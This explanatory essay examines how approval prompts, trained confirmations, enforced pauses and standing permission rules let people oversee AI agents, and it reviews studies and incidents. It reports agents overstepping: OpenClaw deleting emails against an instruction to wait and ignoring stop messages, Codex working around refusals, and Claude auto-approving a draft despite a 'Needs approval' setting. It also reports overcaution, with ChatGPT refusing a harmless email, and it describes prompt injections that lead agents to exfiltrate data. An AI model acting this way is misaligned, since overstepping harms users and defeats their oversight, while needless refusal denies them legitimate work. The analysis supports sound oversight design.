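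Anthropic's explanation, that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring, is reasonable. But users may also interrupt more because an agent that doesn't wait for approval does more in each turn. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so danger was not the main concern. Interrupting an agent can save an hour of misguided work, but it doesn't undo a deletion the agent has already made.

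Some users keep manual approval for particular kinds of work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks every tool call by hand when the agent can change live systems. Engineers at two other companies do the same, or set a rule, when the agent would send something to another person. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their practices may not be typical.

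Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But a block rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether the decisions were correct. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as in Anthropic's internal test, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.996²⁶) of at least one needless block, so the Gusto figure could arise even if none of the commands were dangerous.

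Practitioners' own accounts of how they review requests are more favorable than the results of the planted-command test. *Let the Agent Do It?* combines 18 interviews from the summer of 2026 with a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said careful reading defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

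The survey suggests that people check some requests more carefully than others, though people tend to overstate their own care. About 77% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they didn't expect. Most testers approved the planted command, even though it was the kind of request that should have prompted this extra care. The testers and survey respondents were different people, and only the testers' behaviour was recorded.

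One interviewee also described a problem that approval counts can't measure. After they refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way, and they couldn't tell whether the new approach respected their refusals. Someone who denies access to a password file may mean "don't open this file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and a plain "deny" doesn't specify which.

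### Should design restore the reviewer's attention?

Mitchell and colleagues object to reducing human oversight because people do it poorly. They argue that supervising an automated system erodes the skills needed to supervise it. A person who rarely examines commands gets worse at judging them and then has to take over in the hardest cases. On this view, the design partly causes people's poor performance, and developers should treat the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

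They propose many remedies. Some slow the reviewer down at important moments, for instance by asking what assumption an approval rests on. Others group related actions so the reviewer can judge them together, or leave routine checks to software. Employers could require breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant known errors, as Anthropic did, and give a reviewer who misses one a rest or more training. Planted errors would also make problems less rare. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance.

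The planted-command test supports part of this argument, since people did worse after many prompts. But even if breaks had kept every tester at the early-session level, the testers would still have stopped only about 17% of the commands. To match auto mode on clearly dangerous commands, a remedy would have to make people much better at stopping them than they are when fresh.

Some of the proposed remedies might do that, but the test compared auto mode only with ordinary prompts. Nobody in it answered a question about the command, reviewed actions in groups or had training in what to look for. The results are a good reason to stop relying on ordinary prompts, but they don't rule out that people could do better with a different design.

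The concern about lost skill is also unanswered. Auto mode's block rate didn't fall during a session, but the study doesn't show how well Tomas would judge commands after a year of hardly examining any. He will still have to judge the prompts that appear after repeated blocks, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

One partial answer is to have people review fewer decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending reviewers more actions can make a system less safe, because reviewers tire. Claude Code allows something like this. If Tomas writes a rule that Claude Code must always ask before a release, it will prompt him even in auto mode. But the testers' early results suggest that he could still approve a bad release on the first prompt of the day.

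## Agents that handle email and purchases: who makes them stop and ask

When Claude Code prompts Tomas before a release, the program around the model is holding the command until he answers. Agents that handle email and purchases may stop for other reasons, which give the user different amounts of protection:

- A *requested pause* relies on the user's own words. Lena types "ask me before you send anything", and the model has to follow the instruction.
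- A *trained pause* relies on the model's habits. Its developer has trained it to ask before certain actions, whether or not Lena mentions them.
- An *enforced pause* relies on ordinary software, which doesn't run the action until Lena answers.

An agent may stop and ask because of an instruction, its training, or software that holds the action for approval. In all three cases, the user can see the same thing on the screen, a question from an agent waiting for a reply. But the model can lose or ignore an instruction, a trained model can fail to recognize an action it should ask about, and software can hold only the actions that pass through it.

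### A request that got lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, gave OpenClaw access to her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that manages inboxes and calendars and runs errands online. According to Yue's posts, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted hundreds of emails.

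Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she orders it to stop by instant message while it carries on. She eventually ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed the agent's processes. That worked because it shut down the software, whereas her messages relied on the model to follow them.

Yue blamed a process called compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches the limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier part and the model continues from the shorter version. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and by her account the compressed version left out her instruction to wait, although the model still had the task of tidying the inbox.

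The explanation is plausible, but it rests on Yue's own reading of the session, and she wasn't sure it was complete. Before the incident, she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one. A leftover instruction could help explain why the agent started deleting messages instead of just listing suggestions.

Yue had tested the arrangement for weeks on a "toy" inbox, where it worked. But that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the test couldn't show whether her instruction would be kept when compaction happened. She called this a "rookie mistake", although most people would probably have tested less.

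*The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March and that it came up on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. A speaker there said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, which is more than Yue described in the posts.

Afterwards the agent apologized and said it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule may last longer than a chat message, but the model still has to follow it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes relying on such plain-language rules as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

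*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) takes the incident as evidence that an instruction isn't necessarily an enforced limit, and that a person may step in too late once the agent is running. By April 2026, OpenClaw also had software-enforced lists of the tools each agent could and couldn't use. A block on deletion would have survived compaction, because the software applies it regardless of what the model has read. But it would have needed to cover every way the agent could delete mail.

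### Training an agent to ask

Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025, used websites by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains how the company decided when Operator should ask the user first. OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easy they were to reverse. Operator could search for shoes without asking, but had to ask before buying them, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. It was supposed to refuse some tasks, such as bank transfers and share trading.

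The model also received written instructions, which security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes the part about confirmations. The instructions required Operator to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, deletions, appointments and messages, but not before adding items to a cart. Half of the Magentic-UI participants wanted the same exception.

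Training reinforced those instructions. For a later version of Operator, OpenAI describes additional training data that taught the model when to confirm and when to refuse. Because this learned behavior is part of the model, compaction can't delete it. But training doesn't guarantee the behavior, so OpenAI measured how reliable it was.

In a first test without the protections, the model made 13 errors on 100 typical requests. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medicine reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

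OpenAI then tested the model on 607 tasks and found that it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed one, a measure called *confirmation recall*. OpenAI also reports that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

I doubt that users would get the 90% reduction in mistakes that OpenAI estimates. If the agent asks 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes it asks about. If they caught half, the reduction would be 46%, and if they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did, it would be about 13%. These figures are rough because the tests used different tasks, but OpenAI's estimate seems to count almost every question as a prevented mistake.

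Recall also ignores needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report similar tests of later systems.

| | Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmations in general | 92% | 91% | 94% |
| Financial transactions | Not reported separately | 100% | 100% |
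| High-stakes messages | Not reported separately | 99.9% | 98% |

The tests may have changed between releases, and OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors. Even so, the general figure has hardly changed, while the figures for payments are close to perfect. Prioritizing payments is sensible, but agents still skip some confirmations for routine actions. At 94%, an agent that takes 20 actions needing confirmation has about a 71% chance of skipping at least one confirmation (1 − 0.94²⁰), assuming the misses are independent.

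GPT-5.5's confirmation policy is part of the *system message*, text that the model receives before the conversation begins, so OpenAI can correct the policy quickly without retraining the model. Developers who build products on the model can also adjust when it asks for confirmation. Two shopping assistants built on the same model may therefore stop at different points, and a buyer can't tell from the model's name which actions each one will ask about.

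Operator and ChatGPT agent also had a *watch mode* for sensitive sites such as email. The software paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page, so the pause didn't depend on the model recognizing a risky action. But watch mode checked only that the user was present, and a user can be present without reading the screen.

### What OpenAI's current agent does

OpenAI has since withdrawn both products. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which can control a browser on one of OpenAI's computers.

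According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, as it appeared online in July 2026, the cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments. A task that needed either one stopped. This restriction was more reliable than any confirmation prompt, but it also prevented the agent from finishing the booking for Lena's trip.

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that the browser has been able to sign in since 25 August. By November, OpenAI was saying that the agent asks for confirmation in chat before any action that might be hard to reverse or create a financial, legal or other real commitment, such as a booking or payment. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists similar confirmations for the browser in its desktop app, including one before the agent shares personal information.

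Users also control which websites the cloud browser may open. It can ask about every new site, ask only when an automated check finds the address suspicious, or open any site without asking, which OpenAI advises against. These settings are separate from the confirmations, so if Lena allows a hotel's website, the agent should still ask before it books a room there.

The cloud browser can keep working after Lena closes her computer and can wait if it needs an answer. She no longer has to watch the whole task, as watch mode required on sensitive sites, but she depends more on the agent to ask at the right time.

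### Holding an action in software

An enforced pause works best when the agent uses a connected app. Yan describes a program that receives each of the agent's tool calls before it reaches a service such as email. The program can forward the call, block it or hold it until a person answers. An email held this way stays unsent even if the model fails to follow its instructions.

In a browser, the software has much less information about what an action does, because sending an email and opening a menu are both just clicks. In Operator, as in Magentic-UI, a language model had to judge which clicks needed approval, so the pauses were only as reliable as the model's judgement.

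The agent may also have another way to do the same thing. If Lena requires approval for the connected email app but the agent can open her webmail in a browser, the approval requirement doesn't cover emails it sends there.

### Five agents and their permission settings

Michael and Roesner looked for these controls in products that people use. They set up five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in clean environments, connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account, and gave the desktop agents a local folder. They asked for ordinary tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, under each available setting. They then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

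| Agent | What the user can decide in advance | How the agent gets approval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Nothing | Asks before every action that needs permission |
| Claude chatbot | Always allow, require approval or block each kind of action | Asks the user, but sometimes approves an action automatically |
| Claude Cowork | Access to files and folders | Asks the user |
| Codex | Whether automated review covers the whole session | Asks the user unless automated review is on |
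| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | Michael and Roesner found no permissions to approve or deny |

ChatGPT's chat mode and agent mode were at opposite extremes in how they handled permission. In chat mode, Michael and Roesner couldn't turn off the permission prompts or approve anything ahead of time. In agent mode, the model worked in a remote browser that had no permission settings, and it did things without asking that required permission in chat mode, such as opening Gmail.

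This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it trained the same agent to ask before sending an email. Part of the explanation may be that reading mail wasn't on the list of actions that required the agent to ask. A trained pause also doesn't appear in any menu, so the user can't inspect it or make it stricter. The walkthrough didn't measure how often agent mode asked, so it doesn't contradict the recall figures, but it does show how little a user could do when the model didn't ask.

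With email drafts set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created a draft without asking, and a technical log marked the action as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. When they asked Claude why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The setting's name implies that the user decides, yet the only way to rule out automatic approval was to withdraw access altogether. An unsent draft does little harm, though, and someone who asks for a draft presumably wants one.

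In Claude Cowork, an old session kept its access to a folder even though the app's warning suggested otherwise. Reopening the session restored that access. The only ways Michael and Roesner found to revoke it permanently were through the computer's own settings, where these allowed it, or by uninstalling the app.

Codex made it clearer who was deciding, because its automated review was off until the user turned it on. Once on, it applied to every tool in the session, so Lena couldn't have let it review calendar searches while reviewing emails herself.

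Michael and Roesner conclude that the products push people towards one of two unsatisfactory choices. Users can answer frequent prompts, which causes fatigue, or rely on an automated reviewer whose decisions they can barely see or control. Automated review was sometimes cautious. ChatGPT refused to send a harmless email that imitated a common attack, citing OpenAI's safety checks, but this also took the decision away from the user.

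Five agents from two companies are a small sample, and some of these details will already have changed. For example, the cloud browser's website settings give users a control that agent mode lacked. These settings determine which websites the agent may visit, but a user who trusts a shop's website may still want to approve each purchase there.

### What approval prompts display

Even if an agent always pauses when it should, the pause is only as useful as the prompt that comes with it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* surveys 21 agent products as of April 2026, mostly from public documents, and finds that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. Their prompts range from a bare question to a summary with expandable details.

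| What the user sees | Examples |
|---|---|
| A question such as "Allow this action?" with no context | ChatGPT Actions, which connects ChatGPT to outside services; Manus, a general-purpose agent |
| The raw command | Claude Code |
| The request and why it may be risky | Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent |
| The exact changes to a file | Claude Code and Devin, another coding agent |
| A plan | Devin |
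| A summary that expands to show details | GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

The least detailed prompts are closest to Lena's situation. A programmer can at least read a raw command, but "Allow this action?" gives Lena nothing to compare with what she asked for, so she has to guess even if she reads carefully.

The user's possible answers are also limited. Most commonly, the user can allow or deny the action and have the product remember the choice, often with a button marked "always allow". A remembered approval, like Claude Code's allow rules, can cover more than the user meant. If Lena clicks "always allow" on a correct email to Marta, she may also have approved the next email, to someone else. A few products let the user edit the action or send comments. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, supports editing, which would let Lena correct an address without rejecting the whole email.

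The confirmation prompts in OpenAI's published Operator examples are better than a bare question. In one, the agent says it has drafted an email requesting a password reset, names the recipient and asks whether to send it. In the other, it says it has selected all the emails under a GitHub notifications label and is about to delete them, but it doesn't say how many there are or whether the user can recover them.

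Both questions also come from the model whose work the user is supposed to check. If Operator had selected the wrong emails without detecting the error, it would have displayed the same question. The screenshot beside the question is better evidence because it shows which emails are selected. With a connected app, the software can similarly copy the recipient's address from the tool call into the prompt instead of relying on the model's description.

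### What the buyer confirms

Before OpenAI's agent pays for a purchase, it asks the user in chat, and the user can inspect the live browser before answering. OpenAI's help page says the agent will ask but doesn't specify what information the question will include, such as the seller, the total or the cancellation terms.

Suppose Lena's agent writes, "I'm ready to book the hotel for €390. Shall I go ahead?" She can compare the price with her budget, but the dates, the cancellation terms and the name on the booking may appear only on the hotel's payment page. If she says yes from her phone without opening that page, she is relying on the agent's description of the order, while the hotel will charge her for whatever is on the page. The description and the order can differ, as they did when Magentic-UI listed three items in a pizza order that contained two.

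The agent will also have made many choices by then. If it follows Operator's old rule of not asking before it adds items to a cart, it asks one question at the end of a 30-item grocery order. Thirty separate questions would be worse, but that single approval covers every brand and quantity. The total is the easiest thing to check, so the user could easily miss a wrong item with a plausible price.

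Signing in also makes the agent stop, at least the first time. Lena types her password into a secure form herself, after checking the website's address and a preview of the page. The browser then stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires. If the shop has saved her card, the next purchase may need only a yes from her in chat. Typing the password gave her a reason to look at the page, as entering numbers by hand once did for pilots, and she loses that reason when she no longer has to sign in.

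Some purchases still end with the buyer taking over the browser, because the website blocks agents or the product doesn't support the last step. This is less convenient, but the buyer sees the actual total and delivery address on the shop's own payment page. For an expensive or non-refundable booking, Lena could ask the agent to stop before payment and press "Pay" herself. It would be safer to keep her card details out of the shop's account too, since her request is only an instruction, like the one Yue gave OpenClaw.

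## An experiment with permission rules set in advance

If Lena tires of answering a prompt before every purchase, she could set a standing rule, which is a decision made in advance for a whole class of actions. She could set the rule for purchases to "allow", which lets them all go through; "never", which blocks them all; or "ask", which gives her a confirmation prompt each time.

Phones moved towards standing permission decisions because asking the user every time was unworkable. In the field study *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), apps used a group of especially sensitive permissions 213 times an hour per user. Android 6.0 introduced a compromise that *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) calls "ask-on-first-use". The phone asks the first time an app requests a certain kind of access and applies the answer to later requests.

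Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 similar schemes for agents. Some offer a fixed choice such as "always", "once" or "never", six let users write rules in ordinary language, and five predict the rules from the user's request and other context. None of the 21 fully combines little work for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a language model.

Simple versions of these rules are already in use. The Claude chatbot has them for connected apps, and the owner of a company account can fix them for everyone in the company. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels for connected apps, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". None of the four forbids a particular kind of action, so a user who never wants ChatGPT to send email would apparently have to refuse every request or disconnect their email account.

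Claude Code's users often make their allow rules for commands too broad. A rule about spending or deleting should be easier to get right.

### A simulated day with 18 actions

In August 2026, Yan tested whether such rules protect people who don't work in software. In sessions of about 11 minutes, 113 US residents supervised an imaginary assistant through a fictional day. It sorted out their inbox and calendar in the morning, got them to the airport in the afternoon and finished their trip plans in the evening. The day's stated goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach.

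| Kind of action | Required | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Spending money | Book a $35 ride to the airport | Add $12 travel insurance; buy a $25 lounge pass |
| Sending or publishing | Reply to a dinner host; message a roommate; invite a colleague to a meeting | Call the airport to confirm the flight; post publicly about the trip |
| Deleting | Bin a promotional email; delete a duplicate itinerary | Permanently delete an old work timesheet |
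| Reading private information | None | Read recent bank transactions; read private messages |
| None of these | Five actions, such as searching the inbox and adding the trip to the calendar | None |

All participants saw the same plain description of each action, but permission worked differently in three groups:

- The *prompts* group (34 people) allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- The *review* group (44 people) had help from a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, which had judged each action before the study. It let eight actions run and sent ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions.
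- The *rules* group (35 people) began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four kinds of action. The five actions outside those kinds ran automatically.

The reviewing model could only allow an action or ask about it. Claude Code's automated review can also block actions, so the study doesn't show how well a review with that option would have done. If the model had blocked the ten actions it asked about, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions.

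### Less protection from rules

| | Prompts | Review | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the prompts group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), which left 1.4 more overreach actions per person unblocked. It also blocked about 14.5 points less than the review group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

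The prompts and review groups blocked more overreach than the rules group while still completing 94.1% and 96.9% of required actions, respectively, so they weren't refusing everything. The rules group also had a high completion rate.

Rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with asking every time, but they may not have saved time. The estimated saving was 13 seconds, with a confidence interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. Yan's totals imply that people spent about 31 seconds setting the rules and 98 seconds answering prompts. If they kept the same rules for a second, similar day, they would save about 45 seconds that day compared with the prompts group. Rules could therefore save a good deal of time over months of use, but they would have to protect people better than they did here to be worth using.

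### Why most of the decisions came back

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action, so they would still have to decide on each of these actions when it came up.

The 35 participants in the rules group each faced seven overreach actions, 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. Only two participants approved none. In all, 148 overreach actions ran.

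"Ask" was a sensible choice for most kinds of action, because "never" would have blocked useful actions too. A ban on all spending, for example, would have blocked the ride to the airport. Yan's counts imply that participants set six "never" rules for spending, sending or deleting, and that these blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 required ones.

Private information was different, because nothing in the day's tasks required the assistant to read it. A "never" rule would not have interfered with any task, but only ten participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". If all 35 had chosen "never" and changed nothing else, the group would have blocked 54% of the overreach, about as much as the review group. But when they set the rule, participants had no way of knowing that the tasks wouldn't require private information. Someone who may later want help with a tax return has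 a good reason not to ban an assistant from reading bank records.

Answers to an earlier questionnaire also suggest that people were reluctant to commit themselves. Before the simulated day, participants considered two examples of each kind of action and said whether the assistant should act, ask or never do it. In the rules group, participants answered "act" to both examples or "never" to both in 22 cases. They later set the matching rule in only 11 of these cases and chose "ask" in ten.

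People seem more willing to decide in advance when the question is specific. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 people whether an assistant could share particular data with particular tools, such as a travel booking service. On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of the requests and "never share" for 10.7%. They left about 55% to be decided again next time, whereas 81% of Yan's rules were set to "ask". They were most willing to decide in advance when little was at stake, choosing "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance.

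But a decision made in advance can be a bad one. Some of the requests in this study were for data the assistant didn't need. When participants wrongly believed such data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues also built a model that predicted people's sharing decisions with 85.1% accuracy. It could spare users many prompts, but a model trained on the choices of people who share too much will probably share too much as well.

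### What people let through

The table shows how often people approved three of the overreach actions when prompted. The rules group saw fewer prompts because some people had already set an "allow" or "never" rule for the action.

| Overreach action | Prompts | Review | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Post publicly about the trip | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
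| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The phone call is hard to object to, since it costs nothing, might be useful, and counts as overreach only because nobody requested it. The private messages are more worrying because seventeen people who had told the assistant to ask before reading private information let it read their messages when it asked.

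Some participants approved kinds of actions they had earlier said they would never allow. In the rules group, 56 prompts about overreach matched a questionnaire example to which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the action in context, but it is at least as likely that people find it easier to say no to a general description than to refuse a request from an assistant that is helping them.

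### Possible reasons for the higher approval rate

The rules group had the highest approval rate for all seven overreach actions. Yan's experiment wasn't designed to find out why, but its data can rule out or weaken several explanations.

Part of the difference comes from who saw the prompts. The people most worried about private messages presumably chose "never", which left more relaxed people to answer. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even if the 31 actions blocked by "never" rules had produced prompts and participants had denied every one, the approval rate would still have been 58%, compared with 46% in the review group and 40% in the prompts group.

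The review group saw slightly fewer prompts than the rules group and approved much less overreach, which doesn't fit the idea that people who see fewer prompts assume the bad actions have already been screened out. The comparison isn't perfect, because Yan told the review group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, which made each prompt a mild warning. In the rules group, a prompt meant only that the action involved something like money or a message.

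Approval fatigue doesn't explain the result either, since the group with the most prompts refused the most overreach. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't contradict the evidence from coding agents.

Alternatively, setting rules may have made people feel safe. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, report three experiments in which students revealed more about themselves when they felt more in control of what the researchers would publish. In one, 134 students answered questions about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. Some read that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer, while others could tick a box to give permission. The students with the box disclosed more for publication, although both groups could keep an answer private by leaving it blank. Choosing four rules might reassure people in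 the same way. However, Yan's three groups gave similarly high ratings of how much in control they felt. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the ratings don't directly support this explanation.

The groups might also have differed from the start. Yan assigned the first participants at random, which left 34 people in the prompts group, 44 in the review group and only 16 in the rules group after exclusions. Yan then recruited 19 more people for the rules group alone. Those 19 could have been unusual, but the result is stronger without them. The 16 people randomly assigned to the rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the prompts group (interval from 10 to 40) and 19 points less than the review group (from 4 to 34).

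They also completed about 98% of the required actions, roughly four points more than the prompts group. People with rules therefore let more of both kinds of action through, but the increase was much larger for overreach. The share of required actions that ran exceeded the share of overreach that ran by 54 points in the prompts group, 51 in the review group and about 33 among these 16 people, so they were also worse at telling the two apart.

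Only 16 of the 94 people were in that group, which would rarely happen by chance if each group was equally likely. More people may have given up when they reached the extra step of setting rules. If so, those who stayed may have been more easygoing than the people in the other groups.

A useful follow-up would give some people "ask" rules they hadn't chosen. If these people refused as much overreach as the prompts group, choosing the rules would be the likely cause.

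### When a user wants more than the task requires

Some of the 133 approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan distinguishes between what a task authorizes and what a user prefers, and the two can conflict. A careful person might still want to approve the payment for the $35 ride even though booking it was part of the task, while nearly everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport, which was not. A participant who approved "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" because insurance seemed like a good idea was giving permission for something new, which users are entitled to do.

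Yan also measured how often the outcome for an action matched the preference the participant had stated beforehand for a similar example. They matched 75.2% of the time in the prompts group and 74.1% in the review group. The rules group scored an estimated 3.3 points lower than the review group, with an interval from 10.8 points lower to 4.2 points higher. The study is therefore good evidence that people with rules let an agent go further beyond its task, but it doesn't show that they got less of what they wanted.

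What they wanted is also uncertain, because the messages, the bank account and the $12 were imaginary and nothing was at stake. In real use, the difference between task and preference matters most when something other than the user's interests has shaped the agent's proposal. If a hidden instruction on a hotel's website led Lena's agent to suggest reading her messages "to fill in some details", the suggestion would look as helpful as the ones in the experiment, but a "never" rule would still stop it.

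### Sorting tools and writing narrower rules

Standing rules work only if the software can identify which actions each rule covers. In the experiment, Yan set and checked the category of every action in advance. A real product would have to sort thousands of tools from different companies, so Yan separately tested how well a language model could do this from each tool's name, description and inputs.

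Three people labelled 120 tools by what they could do. The model's label for a tool's main action matched theirs 90% of the time, compared with 78% for a simple keyword search. Some tools can do several things, and the model got the complete set of labels right for 69% of 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions. When the model labelled ten deliberately difficult tools ten times each, five got different action labels on different tries.

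Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure cut the share of missed tools to 11%, but raised the share interrupted needlessly from 4% to 7%. If Lena banned all deletions, roughly one deletion tool in seven might still get past her rule.

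Yan suggests that narrower rules, based on the recipient, the amount, the purpose or the type of data, might make people more willing to decide in advance. Lena could allow email only to Marta's address, instead of banning all email or approving each message. She could also allow bookings until the total reaches €900. Ordinary software could enforce both limits in a connected app, though not as easily in a browser. These rules would take longer to write, and Yan hasn't tested whether people would write them well.

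## An experiment on what an approval prompt should show

Some approval prompts leave out the facts that a person needs to answer them. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks for permission to run the command "npm test", with the description "Run the test suite". The command runs whatever the project's files define as a test, so a user can't tell from the prompt what they are allowing. The prompt would look the same if someone had changed that definition so that the test also emptied a database.

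### Damage that got past the user

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as deleted documents or leaked access keys. Another 49 described demonstrated attacks, and 83 described weaknesses with no known harm.

Problems with user review played a role in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. Six reports involved both problems.

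These counts can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely report a prompt that worked. They show that some users approved harmful actions because the prompt gave them no way to recognize the harm, so reading it more closely wouldn't have helped. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, since people who get many prompts they can't judge end up allowing everything. That is plausible, though the reports can't prove it.

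An uninformative prompt can also be long. In one example, when asked to replace a single word in a file, Codex proposed a script that looked for the file, made the change and searched for the result. The prompt also included an option to stop asking about that kind of edit, which would have covered edits to any file.

People who don't read a whole request often look at one part of it. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31.8% of practitioners said they checked which file a request named, and 25.2% said they focused on the command or title. The file, command and title can all look ordinary even when the action is harmful.

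Users can't rely on repairing the damage later either. Where the reports Zhong and colleagues analysed gave enough detail, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, and at least some of the loss was permanent in 40%.

### Why a short command can hide its effect

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a routine command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. The two projects have different Makefiles, the files of build instructions that the command reads, so a reviewer who is shown only the command sees the same text in both cases.

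The team tested whether automated reviewers do better when they can see a command's effects. It built 102 tasks in which a routine command ran a tool that also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. The team's system, Caper, runs the command in a sandbox and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A second model reads a short report of these effects and decides whether to keep the result or restore the sandbox to its earlier state.

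With the report of observed effects, the reviewing model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. Without it, the model blocked 61.8% of the twins. When the model instead predicted the effects from the command and the project's files, it prevented slightly more harm than it did with the report but still blocked 61.8% of the twins, so only the observed effects let it tell the two kinds of task apart.

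Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.257 offered something closer to a prediction. Users could press Ctrl+E at a command prompt to see a model's explanation of the command.

No people reviewed the effects reports, so the benefit for human reviewers is unknown. Still, Tomas would surely learn more from "overwrites src/app.js" than from the tool's name. The method suits changes to files, which the software can try out and reverse, but not Lena's hotel payment, because trying that out would mean actually paying.

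Zhong and colleagues apply the same idea differently in YoloFS, a system that lets the agent work without a prompt for each command but holds its file changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In a test with 11 routine commands that did hidden damage, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it treated the damage as a normal part of the job, as when it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder. A user could still have rejected those changes, but the test didn't measure how many users would have.

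### Harm that no single step shows

Knowing exactly what an action does may still not be enough to decide whether to approve it. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in one supplier's note cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

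That request looks fine, since the user allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The problem is where the file's contents came from, and the agent had added them several steps earlier. A standing rule that allowed email only to the auditor's address would still allow the message.

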